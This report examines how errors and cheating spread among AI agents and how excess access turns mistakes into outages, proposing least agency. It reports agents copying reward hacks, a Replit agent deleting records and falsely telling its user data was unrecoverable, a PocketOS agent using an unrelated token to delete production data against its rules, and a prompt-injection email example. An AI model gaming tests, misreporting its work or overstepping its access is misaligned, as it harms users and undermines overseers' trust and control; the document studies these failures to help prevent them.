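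Another part of the improvement came from the choice of models. The main experiment used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. LLaMA's average score matches the third agents' average to six decimal places, so LLaMA was evidently always third. The main result therefore can't separate the effect of a third reading from the effect of using LLaMA.

A further test with the models in different orders helps separate them. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first. Reading two earlier answers therefore seems to have helped even the weakest model on this measure, but only a little over half as much as the main result suggests.

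These chains reduced errors, while Xie and colleagues' chains spread them, mostly because the errors were of different kinds. A model that reads a false statement about photosynthesis can correct it because it probably learned the truth in training, but no model learned in training whether a company moved its data last month. In the contagion model, β is lower and δ is higher for public facts than for claims about a particular workplace. Much of what agents tell each other at work is specific to that workplace, including file locations, test results, customer records and what another agent has already done.

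The studies' measures also differ. Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in an answer, whereas Xie and colleagues followed one claim to see whether it survived. A chain can do well on average and still pass on an important error. Even in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, 21% of the tracked claims remained just as unsupported at each handoff, and 7% became less supported.

### Why copies of one model make poor checks

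Adding a reviewer or taking a vote works best when the agents make different mistakes. Suppose three agents each get 10% of questions wrong, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8% of questions. If they always fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong on 10%, and the two extra agents add cost without improving accuracy. If half of each agent's errors are common to all three and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong on about 5.8%.

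Errors are correlated when they tend to occur together. Agents that run the same model are likely to make correlated errors because they share training data, gaps in knowledge and habits of reasoning. Assigning one of them the role of reviewer changes its instructions but not its underlying knowledge. A message that misled the first agent will probably mislead a copy of it as well.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much more harm a shared error does than an isolated one in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They tested six kinds of team, including a parallel vote, a debate and a hierarchy, with each of three Qwen models. All the agents in a team used the same model. The teams answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers put a factual error into the input that all the agents shared, or gave it to just one agent.

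An error at one agent reduced the teams' accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the shared error reduced it by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model. The largest model had the highest accuracy without errors, but the shared error still reduced its accuracy by 21 to 33 points. The loss also depended on the team's design. With the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when all the agents read one another's output, but only from 34% to 28% in a team built around rounds of feedback.

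This experiment imposed the correlation from outside by giving every agent the same false input. It measures how little protection a team offers when copies of a model go wrong together, not how often they do so when left alone. Several agents may agree on an answer only because they all read the same faulty document, and someone looking just at their votes could mistake the agreement for confirmation.

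Two studies also tested self-checking directly. In Xie and colleagues' tests, agents that rechecked their own messages kept a false claim citing company policy out of the final result in at most 6% of runs in each of the three frameworks. Jamshidi and colleagues found that having one model revise its own answer lowered the hallucination score from 0.417 to 0.371. Their mixed chains did better, even when the weakest model came last.

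However, using different models does not reliably fix this, because a second opinion from a different model is more independent but may also be worse. When Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models on a web-browsing benchmark, centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. Debating teams gained 2 points, and most of that probably came from the stronger member.

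Better information may help a team of agents more than another opinion. Yu and colleagues developed REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents) to find where in the team that information would help most. They run the same question with and without an error and measure how much each agent's input and output change. From these pairs they estimate how strongly each agent passes on each kind of error, then combine the estimates along the network to predict the change in the final answer. This effectively replaces the single β of Xie and colleagues with a separate set of numbers for each agent.

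REPA's predictions ranked the teams and conditions well by how strongly errors affected the final output. Their rank correlation with the measured effects averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that ignored the agents in between. On a new benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten subject areas, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. REPA predicted the order of the effects more reliably than their sizes, so it is better suited to comparing designs than to forecasting a failure rate.

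The researchers then used the method to choose one agent in each team and gave it documents retrieved for the question, which let it compare its teammates' claims with text that none of them had written. Compared with no retrieval, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on average, and the teams used 16% more tokens. On two of the three models, this worked about as well as giving the documents to every agent, while using a little over half the tokens.

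### Cheating that spreads

Besides false beliefs, agents pick up ways of working from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the test, but its instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test.

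Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna broke this rule 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated, even though the record was still empty and they had no earlier cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members without it cheated in 4 of 68.

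An accepted cheat suggests that the system permits cheating, and it also provides working code to imitate. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the code the same and changed only how the record described it. When the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Permission therefore matters, but most agents still copied the cheat without it.

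For the same reason, flagging bad work offers limited protection if other agents can still read it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated as well. Xie and colleagues' defence failed in much the same way when it could detect false claims but not block them.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

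The habit also lasted longer within a conversation than outside it. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, even though the record was empty again, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's written notes, so a clean context removed most of the effect, as it can for an agent's own earlier mistakes.

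Models differed widely in how they responded to an accepted cheat. With a single one in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra 58% of the time, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

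Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and repeated the rule, 12 did, and after two such messages, 2 did. The warning was much less effective when the record marked the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after reading the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

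## How speed, retries and broad access turn an error into an outage

A false belief does little harm until an agent acts on it. The damage then depends mainly on how fast the agent acts, how the surrounding software handles failed requests, and how much the agent's credentials let it access. The original error can be trivial. In the best-documented case below, it may have been just a wrong guess about whether a disk held only test data.

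### Actions taken before the agent stops

If an agent takes r actions per second, the number of actions it takes on a wrong belief is

N = r × (time to detect + time to halt)

The time to detect runs from the first wrong action until somebody notices, and the time to halt runs from then until the agent stops. At two actions a second, an agent that goes wrong for two hours takes 14,400 actions. A clerk who repeated the same mistake once a minute would make it 120 times.

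Two hours is a realistic figure. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey in which 32.2% of organisations could contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, in which detection and response took 15 hours on average. An agent taking two actions a second would take 108,000 in that time. Both surveys were backed by vendors, so these figures are rough indications at best.

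A person who notices an agent's error cannot always stop it immediately. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta whose agent began deleting her email in bulk. She saw this and sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept deleting until she terminated the process by hand.

The formula counts actions, not harm, so it works best when every action does about the same amount of harm, as with paid calls to an outside service. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, mention a loop that made 2.3 million calls over one weekend, or about 13 a second if the weekend lasted 48 hours. Another agent, stuck in a retry loop, spent $4,200 in three hours, so each hour of delay cost $1,400. The formula is much less useful when a single action can do all the damage, because cutting the time to halt from two hours to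 one minute doesn't help if the first action deletes the database.

### Retries and overload

Programs usually repeat a failed request, because most failures are brief. This works well when only one program retries, but the attempts multiply when several layers of software do. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its guide to running large systems, describes a user's request that passes through JavaScript in the browser, a frontend server and a backend server on its way to a database. The browser, frontend and backend each make up to four attempts. If the database fails every time, the backend tries four times for each attempt by the frontend, which tries four times for each attempt by the browser. One click therefore produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to the database.

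If every attempt fails, a attempts at each of k layers produce a^k calls, so four attempts at each of three layers produce 64 calls to the database. An agent adds another layer, because the model receives the error message and may call the tool again. Four tries by the agent would turn the 64 calls into 256, and the database may be failing because it is already receiving too many calls.

Retries can also make a small excess of traffic grow. In another of Google's examples, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which are retried a second later along with the next 10,100. It then rejects 200, then 300. If it crashes, its traffic moves to the remaining servers and may overload them too. Reducing new traffic to 9,000 requests a second might not end the overload, because the server may be spending much of its capacity on requests that it will reject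 anyway.

An overload that outlasts its trigger is a metastable failure, a concept described in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021). A trigger, such as a burst of traffic, overloads a system, and a sustaining effect, such as retries, keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. The paper treats the sustaining effect as the root cause because many different triggers can lead to the same state (quoted in Brooker, 2021).

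Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Requests wait in a queue that holds up to 150, and a client that gets no answer within five seconds tries again, up to five times. The researchers raised the traffic to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned it to 5. The server did not recover in the remaining 30 minutes of the simulation, although its capacity was twice the normal traffic.

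The long queue kept the failure going. A full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to clear, so by the time the server reaches a request, the client has given up on it and sent another. Five new requests a second, each with up to five retries, can produce 30 attempts a second, three times what the server can handle. When the researchers shortened the queue to 35, the server recovered because the longest wait was then about 3.5 seconds and answers arrived before the clients gave up.

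Metastable failures are rare but severe. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, studied 22 of them at 11 organisations, mostly from public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half, and the longest, at IBM, lasted over three days. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in the decade before the paper were metastable. Companies run their systems close to the point where these failures can start because it is cheaper. A database that can handle 300 requests a second can serve a system that receives 3,000 if a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database.

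Agents depend on a cache of this kind. At each step, the model needs the whole history of the task, so the server saves its processed form of the earlier text and processes only what is new. When too many agents are active, they push each other's saved text out of the cache, and the server has to process whole histories again. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (2026) describes how this slowdown outlasts the burst that started it, because slow service keeps sessions open longer and more of them then compete for the cache. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) found that suspending work already in progress restored normal service far more reliably than turning away new work.

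Agents can also cause an ordinary retry storm when their model provider has a brief outage. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in language-model services, describes agents that all retry at the same fixed interval, so their requests arrive together each time. In its simulation, 100 agents switch at once to a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. If each retries once a second, they send 6,000 requests a minute, or 400 times the limit. The provider cannot recover while the retries continue, and the agents' owner may still have to pay for partly finished answers.

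The five governments' guidance describes a less orderly version of this problem, in which agents keep replanning and passing vague subtasks to one another. Conventional retries repeat a known request a known number of times, but an agent may try something different each time. This makes the extra load harder to predict and sometimes leads the agent to use a more dangerous tool.

### Credentials that reach beyond the task

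Software often proves it has permission to act by sending a token, a string of characters that works like a password. A conventional script uses only the tokens a programmer gave it, but a coding agent that can search a disk may use any token it finds there. Its blast radius therefore includes everything those tokens unlock, even if its owner didn't intend to give it that access.

A script that gets an "access denied" error usually stops or repeats the same request, but an agent may look for another way to finish the task. This persistence helps make agents useful, but it also makes a forgotten token with wide permissions much more dangerous.

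Sometimes an agent already has more access than its task requires. In one user report that Halamish and Tokarev include, someone asked Claude Code to close a single position in a cryptocurrency account. It wrote and ran code that moved nearly the whole available balance, about 1,446 USDT (a currency tied to the US dollar), into another of the user's accounts. The connection that allowed it to close a position also allowed the transfer. Such connections are probably common, since only 32.7% of organisations in the survey that Mascellino reports limited their agents to the permissions their tasks need (least privilege).

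An agent can delete only what it has access to, so its access limits the damage that speed and retries can cause. If that access is broad enough, a single action can do as much harm as 14,400 actions.

### Replit, Amazon and PocketOS

Three well-known incidents show how a fault becomes damage when a barrier is missing:

| Incident | Fault | Action | Missing barrier | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
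| Replit, July 2025 | Not established | Deleted database records | The limits were only written instructions | 1,206 records lost, though recoverable |
| Amazon, December 2025 | A bad choice of repair | Reportedly deleted and recreated a cloud environment | Excess permissions and no mandatory peer review | One service down in one region, reportedly for 13 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Probably a wrong guess about a disk | Deleted the disk with one command | An account-wide token, with no confirmation or delay | An outage of more than 30 hours |

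Replit sells a coding agent that builds software from requests in plain language. Lemkin, an entrepreneur and investor, was using it to build an application on top of a database of business contacts. According to Huang, whose account follows Fortune's, Lemkin set limits and wrote the key ones in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives. It also generated 4,000 fake user records and falsely told Lemkin that the lost data could not be recovered.

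The capital letters may have made the limits more prominent, but the agent could still delete records. Huang argues that each step looked plausible by itself and that nothing in the system checked where the steps were leading. The false answer about recovery could have been as harmful as the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on recovering data that still existed. Huang describes the fake records as covering the damage. That is possible, but coding agents also routinely produce sample data, so it is hard to establish why the agent created them.

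The Amazon case is harder to reconstruct because the company disputes much of the reporting. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, a summary of a Financial Times investigation, says engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes without oversight. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the system it was working on, and the outage lasted 13 hours. The agent had an operator's permissions, and AWS did not yet require a second person to review such changes. In the Financial Times text, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

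In its own account, Amazon describes a brief interruption in one of its 39 regions to a single service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. Amazon blames a misconfigured role, meaning an incorrect set of permissions, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The company says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption and has since made peer review mandatory for production access. It also calls the newspaper's report of a second outage "entirely false", although the newspaper cited three employees as sources for it.

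The two accounts of the December event conflict less than they seem. Amazon's statement leaves out how long the event lasted and what Kiro did. A misconfigured role can explain why nothing blocked the deletion, but not the decision to delete a working environment. If the reporting is right, Kiro made that decision and the role allowed it, so either a better decision or a narrower role would have prevented the outage. Amazon's argument still supports least agency, because overly broad permissions are dangerous whoever holds them, and the company can fix a role much more easily than it can guarantee a model's judgment.

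This outage is easy to confuse with a much larger one two months earlier. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that the October outage lasted 15 hours and disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, is the best documented of the three, because both the customer and its hosting provider published accounts. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April. The founder's post, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

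1. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. It found that a credential there did not match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the hosting company Railway.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
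4. It sent Railway one command to delete the volume, and Railway's system obeyed immediately.
5. The volume held the company's live data. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups appeared to go with it.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model writes such an answer after the event and may be producing a plausible story, but it does fit the sequence of events. The agent also listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands unless the user requested them.

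Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but by then the deletion was complete. On Saturday morning, customers who had never used the agent arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) puts the outage at more than 30 hours.

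Reports differ on the credential. Crane describes a token for Railway's command-line program and says that every Railway token had full authority. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes an account-scoped token, the broadest of four levels of access. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project or environment, but admits that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Both are probably describing the same token. In both versions, nobody at PocketOS knew that a token for managing web addresses could erase the company's data.

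The accounts also differ on how much data PocketOS lost. Crane wrote while the company was running on a three-month-old backup and believed that all newer data was gone. Halamish and Tokarev, writing a month later, still say that some recent data was permanently lost. But Abdelwahab says that Railway recovered the database and that PocketOS has all its data back. In this account, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway kept separate disaster backups elsewhere. Railway has an interest in this account, but the account is more specific than the others and comes from the company that did the recovery.

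Railway already had a safeguard that would have prevented the outage. When a person deleted a volume through its website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it. When a program deleted a volume through Railway's API, there was no delay. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Railway extended the delay to its API after the PocketOS incident. The earlier design made some sense when most API commands came from tested scripts, but an agent can send a command that nobody has tested or read.

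### Counting the incidents

A destructive decision with too much access behind it was central to all three cases, and retries played no recorded part. The most detailed count for judging how typical this is comes from a study by Halamish and Tokarev for Cyera, a data security company. They collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, including incident databases, press reports and discussion threads. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the data, pick out cases of damage by AI systems and group them, then reviewed the results by hand.

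Several totals from this work are in circulation:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 7,246 | Records collected, before any checking |
| 344 | Verified cases relevant to businesses |
| 188 | Verified cases with direct harm and no outside attacker |
| 218 | The sum of the study's three categories (59 + 22 + 137) |
| 500 | A random sample in a separate analysis, Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem* |

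The second figure is a subset of the first, and the third is a subset of the second. The 218 matches neither 344 nor 188, and the study does not explain why. The categories may cover only some of the 344 cases, or one case may count in several categories. The study also describes the 188 as cases that involved production environments, which is not the same as having no attacker. The 188 is the closest figure for harm without an attack, but it is best given with its definition. The 451 incidents that *The Agent Incident Registry* coded against OWASP's list should not be added to Cyera's total, because they come from a different collection with different rules.

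The largest category is real-world damage, with 137 incidents. Of these, 65 involved deleted data or code, 30 disrupted a service or a physical system, 23 silently corrupted records or results, and 19 lost money. Coding agents working without a confirmation step caused most of the deletions. Silent corruption is probably undercounted, because a deleted database is obvious within minutes while a falsified test result may never be discovered.

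Cyera sells products that protect data from agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Some of its cases also rest on a single user's complaint on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It lists three separate incidents in which a runaway loop led to a $47,000 bill, so at least two of them may be the same story retold. But its researchers are surely right that companies have little reason to publicise their own failures.

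The trend is also hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. At about that time, more companies began using coding agents, and the press and developers paid more attention to the agents' mistakes. Without knowing how many agents were running, we can't tell whether each agent became more or less likely to cause damage. The study is more useful as a catalogue of what goes wrong.

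### Disputed causes

Such a count also depends on knowing that an agent was responsible, and sometimes even the organisation involved gives no clear answer. In autumn 2026, the Swedish edition of the competition show *The Challenge* lost its finished edit weeks before broadcast. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and the agent had deleted the season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI. According to Digital Trends, TV4's programme director did not entirely rule out AI.

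Both explanations could be true. If someone at Mastiff gave an agent permission to delete files it didn't need to touch, both the human factor and the agent contributed, as they seem to have done at Amazon. But the public evidence that an agent was involved comes from a newspaper's unnamed sources, so the case shouldn't count as a confirmed agent failure. The failed backup is better established, since TV4 acknowledged it. The raw footage survived, but the producers had to re-edit the season, and the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027.

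AI played a less direct part in the outages of November 2026. Over about a week, flights were grounded and emails and bank transactions failed across the United States. Officials said the outages were not a coordinated cyberattack. Forlini (2026) reports in Fortune (*'A failure of implementation'*) that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched software patches to the bank outages and to the failure of an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. AI models had been finding security flaws faster than staff could test the fixes. Bank of America alone had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

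This can happen without any agent acting by itself. The speed problem resembles the one in the exposure formula, except that here AI raised the rate at which people made risky changes. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance was more forgiving, and compared the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack. Whether the rush was worthwhile depends on how soon attackers would have used the flaws, which can't be determined from the outages. How much information the AI tools gave the people who approved the patches is also unclear. Warner's team connected the patches only to the NSA and the banks, so the grounded flights may have had another cause.

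## What least agency limits that least privilege does not

Narrower permissions would have prevented the outage at PocketOS and, if the reporting is right, the one at Amazon. They would not help in OWASP's false-alert example, where the harm comes from how the agents use permissions they need. The detection agent has to send alerts and the defence agents have to isolate machines, so an auditor who compared each agent's permissions with its job would find nothing to remove.

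Least agency builds on the older rule of least privilege in an attempt to limit this kind of harm as well.

### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that a person or program holds only the permissions its task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it as one of eight design principles for secure systems. Security engineers still use two terms from the paper's glossary. A principal is whatever a system grants authority to, such as a user or a program. A permission is one form of access to one thing, so reading a file and writing to it require separate permissions.

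An organisation's permissions form a long list, with entries such as "the detection agent may read the server logs". To apply least privilege, an auditor removes from the list whatever each principal's job does not require. An agent with no permission to delete the logs then can't delete them, whether it hallucinates a reason to or an attacker supplies one.

But an entry in the list records only who may do what to which resource. It usually leaves out how often, in what order, at whose request and after whose approval.

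### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has less. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. The compiler had a licence to write files in that directory because it recorded usage statistics there.
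2. Users could give the compiler the name of a file in which to put debugging output.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the output.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and agreed.
5. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

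A tighter permission would have solved only part of the problem. If Tymshare had let the compiler write only to the statistics file, the billing records would have been safe, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics file by giving its name to the compiler. The compiler needed permission to write to that file.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not indicate which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the right to use an object. With capabilities, the user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of its name. The user had no ticket for the billing file, so the trick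 would have failed.

An AI agent is in much the same position as the compiler. An email assistant, for example, acts with its owner's authority and reads messages from strangers. It has a harder time keeping its owner's instructions apart from outside text, because the compiler received the file name separately from its own instructions, while a language model receives everything as one text. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) points out that current models do not rigorously separate the two. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, OWASP covers the confused deputy under identity and privilege abuse.

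The same thing can happen without an attacker, as when the defence agents in OWASP's example act on a mistaken alert.

### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

OWASP's three causes of excessive agency, turned round, give a working definition of least agency:

| Part | What it covers | An example of excess | A matching limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | What the agent's tools can do | A tool for reading documents can also delete them | A tool that only reads |
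| Permissions | What other systems allow the agent's account to do | A tool for reading a database logs in with an account that can change records | A read-only account |
| Autonomy | What the agent may do without anyone's approval | A tool deletes a user's documents without asking | The user confirms each deletion |

Limiting an agent's functions overlaps with limiting its permissions, but the two limits fail in different ways. A mail tool with no send function can't send mail, but if its token allows sending, an agent that can write code might use the token directly, as the PocketOS agent did with the token it found in an unrelated file. With a read-only token, the mail service would refuse the request however the agent made it. Agents often get excess functionality by accident, as in OWASP's example of a tool that a team tried during development, replaced with a better one and never disconnected.

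OWASP illustrates all three parts with an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email. The developer has chosen a mail tool that can also send messages. A malicious email tricks the assistant into searching the inbox for private information and forwarding it to the attacker. Any one of three changes would prevent the leak: a tool that can only read mail, a token that only permits reading, or a rule that the user must check every draft and press "send".

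The first two changes have almost no drawback, since summarising mail doesn't require sending it. The third takes up the user's time and works only if the user reads the drafts. But if the assistant's job includes answering mail, it needs both the function and the permission to send, so only the third change is still possible.

Least privilege limits an agent's permissions and, on a generous reading, its functionality, but not its autonomy. Suppose a shop has two refund agents. Both can look up orders, read the returns policy and call the payment system, and both use accounts that allow refunds of up to $200. The program around the first agent holds each refund until an employee approves it, while the second agent sends its refunds immediately. Both agents pass an audit of their permissions, because neither can do its job without being able to issue refunds.

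Suppose both agents misread the policy and take the 30-day return period to be 90 days. Of the 100 requests that arrive each day, 15 fall between the two limits, and these average $60 each. On the first day the second agent pays out $900 that the shop does not owe, and it pays about the same every day until someone checks the accounts. The first agent makes the same 15 mistakes, but only in drafts, so an employee who spots the first one can correct the agent before the shop loses anything. If the employee approves all the drafts without looking, the shop still loses $900, so the approval step has to be designed to make employees check them.

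It also matters where the shop puts the approval step. OWASP accepts an approval either in the agent's tool or in the system that the tool calls. If the payment system refused any refund without an employee's approval, the drafting agent would have fewer permissions than the other agent, and least privilege would be enough to tell them apart. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes Google's open-source returns agent, which keeps its safeguards outside the model on the assumption that someone may manipulate the model.

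### Whether the task needs an agent

Least agency starts with the decision whether to use an agent at all, while least privilege only restricts what a given program may do. HUMAN Security's *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) explains OWASP's principle as giving agents no more autonomy than the business problem justifies, which for some problems is none.

The shop in the refund example could choose from at least three designs:

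- A fixed program refunds any order under $200 that comes back within 30 days. It uses no language model, and the staff can test every branch before they switch it on.
- A fixed program calls a model once per request, to sort the customer's message into categories such as "damaged" or "wrong item", and handles the rest by rule. If the model picks the wrong category, the mistake affects one refund. The model never works from a history of its own errors, so it can't build on them.
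- An agent reads the correspondence, decides what to look up and settles the refund.

The shop needs the agent for unusual requests, such as one from a customer who received half of two different orders, one of them a gift. But it can use fixed rules for routine requests and send the agent only the rest. If the agent then gets one request in ten, it has 90% fewer opportunities for error, even though its permissions haven't changed.

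Fixed programs have their own drawbacks. Someone must write and update the rules, and a rigid rule will turn away some customers who deserve a refund. OWASP's principle includes no method for weighing these drawbacks against the risks of an agent. The word "justifies" leaves that judgment to whoever is responsible for the business problem, who may also be the person most eager to try an agent.

A company can also apply least agency to agents it doesn't own. HUMAN Security, which sells controls for this purpose, suggests that a website let a visiting shopping agent compare prices but not log in and edit account details.

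### Parisel's theory of least autonomy

OWASP's three parts describe one agent at a time and have no scale for measuring them. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) tries to measure the authority that builds up when several agents' permissions combine. The method uses a map of the organisation, a sensitivity label for each resource and a list of what each agent can read and write.

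The map is a tree. The whole company is at the top, with divisions below it, then departments, then single resources such as files and message queues. To find how far apart two resources are, take the smallest unit that contains both and count its depth D, where the company as a whole has depth 0. The distance is

2^−(2D + 1)

Two resources that share only the company are 0.5 apart. If they are in the same division (D = 1), the distance is 0.125, and if they are in the same department (D = 2), it is about 0.031. Each further shared level divides the distance by four. A resource's distance from itself is zero.

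Parisel then multiplies the distance by a number between 1 and 2 for sensitivity:

| Type of control recorded for the resource | No special sensitivity | Either confidential or in need of protection from tampering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | – | – |
| Approval of someone else's access | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Direct access | 1.20 | 1.75 | 2.00 |

A resource also inherits the labels of the units above it, so a file in a confidential folder counts as confidential. When two resources have different multipliers, the larger one applies. Parisel calls the product a compositional blast radius. Unlike the usual blast radius, it is a score for a pair of actions.

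The next step is the influence graph, a diagram in which each agent is a point. An arrow runs from one agent to another if they meet two conditions. First, they must have a point of contact, which means that either the first agent can write to something the second can read, or the two can message each other directly. Parisel counts direct messaging as contact in both directions, because even a reply to an order can influence the agent that gave it.

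Second, the pair's influence potential must reach a threshold, θ (theta), that the organisation sets. If the agents share a resource, the potential is the highest score for any pairing of something the first can write with something the second can read. If they can message each other, it is the highest score for any pairing of something the first can do with something the second can do.

Take a company whose Engineering and Finance divisions are both directly under the top of the tree. An engineering agent writes tickets to a queue that belongs to Engineering. A finance agent reads the tickets and can also read the payroll. To keep the example small, neither has any other permissions. The payroll is confidential and has a multiplier of 1.75, while the queue has a multiplier of 1. The calculation goes like this:

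1. The engineering agent can write to the queue and the finance agent can read it, so they have a point of contact.
2. The finance agent can read two things. The score between the queue and itself is 0. The queue and the payroll have only the company in common, so their distance is 0.5, and the score is 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875.
3. The influence potential is the higher of the two scores, 0.875.
4. Parisel's own example uses a θ of 0.21875. The potential is above that, so an arrow runs from the engineering agent to the finance agent.

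Parisel defines an agent's effective autonomy as its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. The engineering agent's effective autonomy therefore includes reading the payroll, though no access list gives it that permission. An auditor checking for least privilege would see the engineering agent as a program that writes tickets.

A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. No agent's effective autonomy may contain two actions whose score exceeds a budget, which Parisel's example sets at 0.5. The organisation must have explicitly approved every arrow. The system must also ensure that no group of agents can bypass a control by combining what they can do.

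Both agents in the ticket example exceed the budget, the engineering agent because it can reach the finance agent and the finance agent because it already reads from both divisions. The company could fix this by moving payroll access to a separate agent that does not read tickets. The influence potential would then fall to zero and the arrow would disappear, even though the finance agent would still read every ticket.

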